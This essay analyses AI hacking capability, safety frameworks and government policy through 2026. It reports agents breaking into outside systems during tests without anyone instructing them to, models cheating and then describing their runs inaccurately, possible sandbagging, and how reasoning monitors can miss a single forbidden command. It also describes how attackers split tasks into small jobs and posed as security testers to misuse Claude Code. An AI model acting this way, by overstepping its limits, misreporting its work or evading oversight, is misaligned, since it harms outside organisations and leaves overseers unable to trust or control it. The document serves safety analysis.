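One of those four break-ins, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026 but wasn't found until August. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed it because the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff later found it while gathering records to share with METR. UK AISI discovered its own incident when security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody could have predicted from hacking scores whether Anthropic or UK AISI would notice its incident sooner.

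Asking the agent is an unreliable alternative. When UK AISI asked models about runs in which they had cheated, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. It often did not mention the cheating, and Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. Some models did consider whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

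This seems to conflict with Rein's experience at Anthropic, where monitors would have caught a hostile agent almost immediately if they had read its notes. The difference is probably that an agent has to work out a long plan in writing but can run a single forbidden command without doing so. Monitors that read reasoning should therefore be better at catching an attempt to set up a lasting rogue deployment than a quick break-in.

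The claim that hacking skill measures danger is most plausible when it comes to detection, because skill affects an agent's chance of being caught. UK AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often. An agent that hacks well enough could also switch off the monitoring. So far, though, agents have been better at hacking than at hiding it. METR found that they did significantly worse when a task required stealth.

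### What a low score can rule out

Hacking scores are most useful when they are low, because an agent that cannot break into a practice website will not break into a bank, regardless of its goals or how badly its operators monitor it. This helps because ability is easier to test than motive. A tester can see whether a model solves a hard problem, but a model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested. Even a low score is not conclusive, though, since a model could fail on purpose.

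The same logic applies to every essential step. An agent that can hack a server but cannot install a working model there will not spread as a self-sustaining copy, as the earlier Claude models showed. A low score on one essential step is enough to rule out the outcome, but after a high score the other steps still have to be tested. Hacking is not essential to every danger, though. An agent that already has an employee's permissions could start a small rogue deployment even with a poor hacking score.

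Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld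 from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

The limits that reassured METR are unlikely to have been limits in the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's report covers Mythos 5, whose predecessor had already completed every long task in UK AISI's cyber suite by May. Agents were still bad at acting covertly, which is a different skill from breaking into systems. Someone who judged these models by their hacking scores alone would have rated them far more dangerous than METR did.

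Weak hacking skill is reassuring only while it lasts, and recent trends suggest that may not be long. Suppose an attack would take a human expert eight hours and the best model can manage only two-hour tasks. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, the model's successors will reach eight hours in a little over nine months. It may happen sooner, because the same model can improve after it is tested. The version of Mythos Preview that first completed Cooling Tower was newer than the one UK AISI tested before release. An attacker or a runaway agent also need not stay within a 2.5-million-token limit.

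Tests can also become too easy before models become dangerous. To conclude that a model is too weak to do something, testers need to find tasks that it fails. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

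In November, METR reached a similarly qualified conclusion about a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

If a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm, it has to show that the model will rarely try, or that someone will stop the model when it does. METR trusted these parts of Anthropic's argument least.

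## Did hacking replace self-replication in AI companies' safety frameworks?

Hacking did not replace self-replication in the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each stopped treating self-replication as a capability that triggers safeguards. OpenAI and Google already had rules on cyber by then, and Anthropic's main policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026. The categories that grew were automated AI research and sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

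The causal claim would be stronger if a company had moved its concern about replication into its cyber rules. OpenAI came closest to doing this.

### Side by side in 2023

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test, with separate entries for cyber-offence, self-proliferation and AI development. Self-proliferation also included hacking, because a model might break out by exploiting a flaw in the system it ran on and might earn money through ransomware.

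Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR tested an early version and found that it could not replicate on its own. METR also introduced the idea of safety frameworks that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve in all. Anthropic wrote the first with METR's advice, which probably helps explain why replication was so prominent in it.

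### Anthropic drops its replication trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous materials. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

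Anthropic listed hacking as an example of misuse, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set no separate threshold for hacking and planned to work on biological weapons first. It treated replication as a separate risk, posed by systems that could cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

Even so, the replication test consisted largely of hacking. Three of Anthropic's five sample tasks required the model to steal credentials, exploit a flaw in a web service or spread an AI agent to poorly protected machines. A model would meet the trigger by passing at least half the tasks, or three of the five. Only two tasks involved no attack, so a model would have to succeed at some kind of hacking to meet the trigger.

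The five tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic later acknowledged using different ones in its actual tests. They still show that Anthropic had linked hacking with runaway agents by September 2023. But this policy treated hacking as a sign of dangerous autonomy, whereas the causal claim requires that worry about autonomy made hacking a higher priority.

Even when replication was a formal trigger for stricter security, that security was mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model and using it as a weapon. Anthropic thought a level 3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world, or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights.

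The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. A model would reach it by completing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require them. Anthropic called the checkpoint a step towards automated AI research and "other capabilities that may warrant similar attention (for example, autonomous replication)".

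Hacking did not replace self-replication in Anthropic's framework; AI research gained a threshold instead. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic put "Cyber Operations" on a list of capabilities to investigate, defining it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". It did not yet know where to set a threshold for this capability, and thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same skills.

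Anthropic gave its reason for the change in the policy's changelog. It had made replication a trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that these capabilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic did not say what had changed its mind. Anthropic had decided only that early signs of replication were not dangerous enough to require ASL-3, which leaves open how it would regard an agent that could replicate reliably.

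*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review, faults the 2024 policy for calling only for security. The 2023 policy had called for containment, which covered both people stealing a model and a model escaping. Apart from one mention of replication, the reviewer found nothing in the 2024 policy about models copying themselves out, scheming or control. This somewhat overstates the change, because the policy's rules on AI research still reflected concern about uncontrolled models. Anthropic expected to need a strong case about "the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals" once a model crossed the AI research threshold.

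The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the same checkpoint and the same entry for cyber. Anthropic fully rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and for automated research, but not for replication or cyber.

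The sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic mainly had in mind systems inside AI companies, which might manipulate their successors' training or tamper with the evidence about their safety, neither of which requires hacking.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, calls this threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Its changelog helps explain where the idea came from. In May 2025, when Anthropic explained why ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, it wrote that the danger from automated researchers came from "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and generally did not depend on stolen weights. Later that year, METR similarly shifted its focus from agents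 that escape to agents that stay inside the company.

### Was cyber ever a threshold at Anthropic?

No version of Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold for cyber, although the company sometimes tested models against one. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the Claude 3 model card had separate tests for replication, biology and cyber, each with its own boundary for ASL-3. Under the 2023 policy, a model that made catastrophic cyberattacks much easier could also have met the general misuse trigger.

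A summary dated 13 February 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, is misleading on this point. It listed "Cyber Operations" as Anthropic's cyber threshold, but Anthropic had said in the version of its framework then in force that the exact threshold was not clear. Version 3.0 took effect eleven days later without the "Cyber Operations" entry.

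Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy why it left cyber out, but it does say that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that separate documents will deal with any legal requirements that go further. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet a Californian law. It covers cyber offence as well as sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers for assessing models. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed obligations for all frontier developers, again listing offensive cyber operations separately from loss of control.

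Anthropic's strictest measures on cyber have likewise come from outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, the policy had no cyber threshold. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that its public models block most cyber work to limit "the harmful activities malicious actors can carry out". Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Vetting customers makes sense as protection against human attackers, but it would do little about an agent that starts hacking on its own inside Anthropic.

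### OpenAI splits autonomy in two

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It listed replication under model autonomy, at the highest risk level. OpenAI worried about autonomy partly because people could use autonomous models for large-scale misuse that adapts and resists attempts to stop it, and partly because a model would need autonomy to escape, acquire resources or improve itself. Replication was therefore partly a misuse concern from the start.

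Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI split the old autonomy category, keeping self-improvement on the list of capabilities that trigger safeguards and moving replication to a research category for further study. Cybersecurity had already been on the list since 2023.

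OpenAI's 2025 criteria suggest that replication lost its place as a tracked danger at least partly because it was hard to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The research categories are for dangers that OpenAI understands poorly or lacks good ways to test. RepliBench, a benchmark for replication, came out the same year. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which could also mean that OpenAI considered replication less important.

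This somewhat supports the idea of hacking as a testable stand-in, since OpenAI kept the danger it could measure. OpenAI's replication category covers models that could survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and cause severe harm without using any capability OpenAI already tracks, so an agent that spread by hacking would presumably belong under cybersecurity instead.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis, OpenAI must secure any model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, and must protect it against misuse before releasing it to the public. For large-scale use inside the company, OpenAI "probably" also needs safeguards against misalignment. If this reading is correct, OpenAI had decided by April 2025 that a model with advanced hacking skills could be dangerous even if no outsider had access to it.

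That is the best evidence for the causal claim in any of the three companies' frameworks, but it has two weaknesses. The "probably" suggests that even a close reader found the rule unclear, and the rule concerns what OpenAI does about hacking skill rather than why it began tracking it. A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, keeps the two dangers apart, with one set of risk tiers for cyber offence and another for loss of control.

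### Google DeepMind keeps cyber and drops copying

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with warning levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware, which it could do without hacking anything. The two cybersecurity levels covered helping an amateur carry out severe attacks and fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations.

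Google removed the autonomy level in the second version, in February 2025. It kept both cyber levels and added a way to monitor for deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. In announcing the update, Google highlighted this addition, stronger security and a clearer procedure for deployment safeguards. None of these changes explains why it removed replication.

By the third version, in September 2025, Google had also dropped the separate level for automated cyberattacks. The remaining cyber level, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, applies to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", where uplift means help that makes human attackers more capable. In the same version, Google expanded its rules on misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Google's cyber rules thus focused less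 on autonomy than before, although they should have focused more on it if Google had moved its worry about replication into cyber.

| Framework | Date | Cyber | Self-replication | AI research and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Example of misuse, no separate threshold | Trigger for ASL-3 | Automated research suggested as a sign of level 4 |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Under investigation, no threshold | Example of what a checkpoint might lead to | New threshold for automated research |
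| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Research threshold split in two |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | No threshold | No threshold | Thresholds for automated research and for sabotage or misalignment |
| OpenAI trial version | December 2023 | Tracked | Part of "model autonomy", tracked | Self-improvement also part of "model autonomy" |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Tracked | Research category | Self-improvement tracked |
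| Google DeepMind 1 | May 2024 | Two levels: helping amateurs, automating attacks | One level | Levels for machine learning research |
| Google DeepMind 2 | February 2025 | Two levels | None | Research levels kept, deceptive alignment added |
| Google DeepMind 3 | September 2025 | One level: helping attackers | None | Research levels kept, rules on misalignment expanded |

### What companies mean by an autonomous attack

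The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds had converged on two dangers: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out an attack from start to finish "without human intervention". Companies' cyber rules often use the word "autonomous", which can make them look like rules about runaway agents.

The Forum worries about the speed and scale of automated attacks, which could run around the clock against many targets and overwhelm defenders. A person could still have chosen the targets and started the attack. OpenAI's highest cyber level, for instance, includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". In these rules, autonomy means that the model needs no human help. The Hugging Face attack was autonomous in a stronger sense, because nobody had wanted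 it.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse, where attackers exploit a model's abilities, from "unintentional hazards that emerge from a model's cyber capabilities". But it says little more about the unintentional kind, and it devotes its chapter on safeguards to "misuse mitigations". It quotes the cyber thresholds of six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and none of these thresholds mentions a model that attacks against its operator's wishes. Microsoft defines most of its levels by how much a model helps a person with limited skills, and one of Meta's thresholds is about fraud and scams.

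A threshold for automated attacks would still catch many of the models that could be dangerous outside human control. Testing whether criminals could leave an attack entirely to a model means testing whether the model can work unaided, an ability a runaway agent would also need. This overlap supports the shared-capability claim. It also means that companies could have tested for a runaway agent's skills while thinking only about criminals.

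### Where the worry about replication went

One reading of this history is that companies moved their concern about replication into hacking and automated AI research. The AI research part of this reading fits all three companies. Anthropic added its AI research threshold in the same revision that demoted replication, and attached its main requirement on misaligned goals to that threshold. OpenAI kept self-improvement when it split up the autonomy category. Google already had levels for AI research and added rules on misalignment in the version that dropped replication.

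The claim that hacking replaced self-replication fits only OpenAI, and only partly. OpenAI's definition of replication leaves hacking to the cyber category, and its cyber rules may require protection against misalignment. From October 2024, Anthropic had no threshold for either replication or cyber. Google's cyber rules ended up focused more narrowly on misuse than they were at the start.

The rival reading is that the companies decided replication was less pressing and kept cyber in their frameworks because of human attackers. Their stated reasons fit the claim about cyber well. Anthropic blocks cyber work to hinder malicious actors, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) warned of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". The claim about replication has weaker support. Anthropic said only that early signs of replication did not justify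 ASL-3, OpenAI's criteria suggest that measurement was part of the problem, and Google's announcement offered no reason. Replication scores in the UK institute's tests were also rising steeply during this period, which would be surprising if the danger were receding.

A less charitable explanation is that companies change triggers that become inconvenient as their models get close to them. The commenter who criticised Anthropic's 2024 policy also complained that almost nothing in it was fixed in advance, and that a year of extra information should have allowed firmer commitments. No document shows that this was Anthropic's motive, and the company kept firm requirements for biological weapons. But when a company changes a trigger without giving its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something reassuring or relaxed a rule that was about to apply.

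Frameworks are also an imperfect record of what worries a company. A reader of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in March 2026 would have concluded that cyber was a minor concern, but a month later the company restricted a model because of its hacking skill. The documents are most useful for establishing which concerns companies had written down by a given date, and OpenAI listed cyber from the beginning.

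The clearest sign of agents' behaviour changing a framework came in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework. It was also tightening its sandboxes and limiting its research systems' network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests. An agent that nobody had told to leave its test environment did affect OpenAI's policy on hacking, but the company had already been tracking cyber risk for more than two and a half years.

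## Did governments act on AI hacking because of autonomous agents or human attackers?

Until July 2026, governments acted on AI hacking mainly because they feared human attackers. Their official texts mostly describe AI as helping people carry out cyberattacks, and put uncontrolled AI under a separate heading. The main exception is a 2025 California law, which covers cyberattacks that an AI model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The July 2026 break-ins gave regulators a reason to ask how companies contain their agents, but by then governments had been officially concerned about AI hacking for almost three years.

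### The attacker in the official texts

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

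The cyber example refers to "enabling" an operation, which implies that somebody else conducts it, though it does not name an attacker. The definition also covered models whose developers had added safeguards to stop "users" from taking advantage of dangerous abilities, so its drafters had people in mind. Evasion of control was a separate example, and a model could qualify through any one of the three examples. Researchers at CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, also counted them as three potential national security risks.

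President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is still useful evidence about timing, because it named hacking as a federal concern in 2023, when agents were too unreliable to carry out much of an attack alone.

The European Union separated hacking from loss of control more firmly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes cyber offence partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". It lists self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals under loss of control, but does not list hacking there.

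The code's practical rules separate the two dangers less clearly. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not anyone intended the breach. Such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The code also counts AI models among possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. By July 2025, its drafters had therefore considered that a model could be an intruder, although they defined the risk of cyber offence in terms of human attackers.

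The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, has no legal force, but more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It classes cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. It connects the two only in the loss-of-control chapter, which notes that a system might use offensive cyber skills to stop people from regaining control. According to the report, criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their attacks, whereas current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover Mythos or the break-ins of 2026.

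California took a different approach in *SB 53* (2025), which became law that September and requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if it involves a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill uses the same wording.

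This definition depends on how much a person supervised the attack, regardless of who wanted it. It could cover an attack by an agent that a criminal launched and left alone, or by an agent acting on its own initiative. It would not cover an attack in which a criminal directed every step, even if the damage were the same. California's lawmakers did not explain this choice in the bill, but they may have thought that existing criminal law already dealt with attacks that people direct. In their opening findings, they list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and loss of control as separate examples of catastrophic risk, so they did not treat hacking simply as a sign of runaway AI.

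Even this law fits the events of 2026 poorly. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so it would probably have been reportable only under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls and in doing so materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

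### The espionage campaign of 2025

Six weeks after California passed its law, officials had a real attack to consider, the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that relied on Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

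The attackers had built software that used Claude Code to run groups of agents. A person entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for real security firms and told Claude it was testing defences. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen logins and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It also documented its work in enough detail for another team to take over.

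In Anthropic's full report, the figure of 80 to 90 percent automation refers to tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was roughly 1 to 14 percent. But the person spent those minutes deciding whether the attack should go ahead, so the share of work is a poor guide to who was in charge.

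Claude sometimes reported logins that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security professionals doubted the report, partly because it contained little evidence that anyone else could check. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that investigators usually publish technical traces of an intrusion, such as the tools and computers the attackers used, so that other organisations can find out whether they are victims too. Anthropic published none. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the security company Volexity had included such traces a month earlier, when it reported that another group with suspected links to China was using language models.

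Others questioned the autonomy figure. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things "that nobody else can". Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the attackers' requests, but did not show the calculation. It also corrected its shorter public post a day after publication, changing the attack's peak from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

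The attackers used ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Because few of their attacks succeeded, Ars Technica asks whether they might have broken into more organisations by using more people and less AI.

These objections cast more doubt on whether the campaign was a turning point than on whether it happened. Anthropic could see what its own model had done, which no victim could, and it disclosed failures that made its product look bad. Mythos Preview's later success on undefended practice networks also makes it more believable that the campaign was highly autonomous, although Mythos was a much stronger model than the one the attackers used.

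The campaign is better evidence of concern about spies than about agents acting outside human control. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse, wrote the report, and the company responded by improving its detection of malicious users. The cyberattack clause in California's law probably wouldn't cover the campaign, even if it had caused $1 billion of damage, because people approved each major step.

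News of the campaign reached politicians quickly. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun thought Anthropic wanted to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does compete with the developers of such models, but this does not show that it invented the campaign. Within three months, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited the 80 to 90 percent figure and attributed it to an unnamed developer.

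### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

The campaign involved a model that anyone could pay to use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme as a response to how "strikingly capable" the model was at computer security.

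Anthropic's researchers gave a more precise reason in May. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and the second step is often harder. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack. They call its skill at developing exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted release.

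The plan was to give defenders a head start. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare because other models would probably have similar skills soon. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

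This reasoning assumes a human attacker. The restriction, like Anthropic's later vetting of customers, would do little about a model that misbehaved inside the company. Cheng and colleagues write "one of", which leaves room for other motives, and Anthropic disclosed the early version's escape on the day it announced the restriction. But the reasons Anthropic's researchers gave for the restriction concern what the model could do to other people's software.

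Outside tests suggest that the advance was real, even though Anthropic had something to gain from presenting its model as too powerful to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

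### The American order of June 2026

Mythos changed policy in Washington within two months. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly tried to remove AI rules. Defense One (2026) reports that the administration's approach shifted as Mythos drove discussions in government about how quickly advanced AI could find flaws across computer networks. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern.

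In May, Trump declined to sign an order on AI and security because it might stifle innovation. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a very similar one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was that the government would get access to new models 30 days before release instead of 90. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, notes that Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations the day Trump signed, and that developers remain free to release their models.

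The order, number 14409, applies to "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, officials had until 1 August to define these, and would use a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities qualified it. A model that was good at escaping human control but poor at hacking would presumably not qualify. Biden's order had listed evasion of control as a separate danger, so American policymakers gave uncontrolled AI less formal attention as they focused more on cyber.

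Davis Wright Tremaine links the order to fears that "nation-state adversaries and other malicious actors" would use AI to attack faster than existing defences could handle. This is a law firm's interpretation of the politics, but it agrees with Defense One's account. Both accounts predate the July break-ins.

Brianna Rosen of IAPS called the focus on cyber understandable but argued that officials should also consider dangerous capabilities in other fields. Her criticism would make little sense if the order's focus on hacking were a stand-in for AI risk in general. Officials may also use the 30 days to look for signs of misalignment, in which case a model's hacking skill would determine whether anyone checks its behaviour. Nothing in these accounts suggests the order was meant for this.

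### The order of events

| Date | Event | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Unnamed attackers, probably human; AI evading control listed separately |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | "Malicious actors"; loss of control listed separately |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | AI attacking without meaningful human oversight |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports the espionage campaign | A state-sponsored group using agents |
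| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Criminals and state-linked groups |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | People who might use it to attack |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | Hostile states and other attackers |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins | Agents that nobody told to attack outsiders |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | Weak controls inside companies |
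| October to December 2026 | US and EU inquiries | Companies' handling of safety incidents |

The public learned in July 2026 that agents had attacked outside organisations, so every major government step before then, including the American order, must have had another cause.

This test rules out the July incidents as the cause, but not the fear of such incidents. Biden's order shows that some officials were already worried about AI evading control in 2023. If that worry had made cyber a higher priority, officials would probably have mentioned it when explaining their cyber rules. The Californian definition is the only clear sign of it in these texts, and it is part of a state law that applies to damage on an enormous scale.

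### Regulators turn to the companies

After July, regulators had incidents to consider that involved no human attacker. The European Commission's response is the most clearly connected to them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

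The European Commission did not gain the power to act until 2 August, weeks after the attack. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would mean it does not cover the tests that went wrong. If they are right, the law would apply more clearly to a model that criminals can buy than to an agent that escapes during its developer's tests.

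In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry is weaker evidence of a change in reasoning because it started in the summer, possibly before the disclosures, and relies on the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC could pursue a company for misleading customers about safety without taking a view on whether agents might escape human control.

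The White House signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had broken into outside organisations.

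Auditors and internal controls would do little to stop a foreign spy agency from hacking with an open-weight model. They make more sense if the problem is that companies do not know what their own agents are doing. It is therefore easier to read the accord as a reaction to the break-ins than to read the June order as a response to fear of agents. But general pressure for oversight of AI companies could have led to the same commitments, and the timing alone does not show which was the cause.

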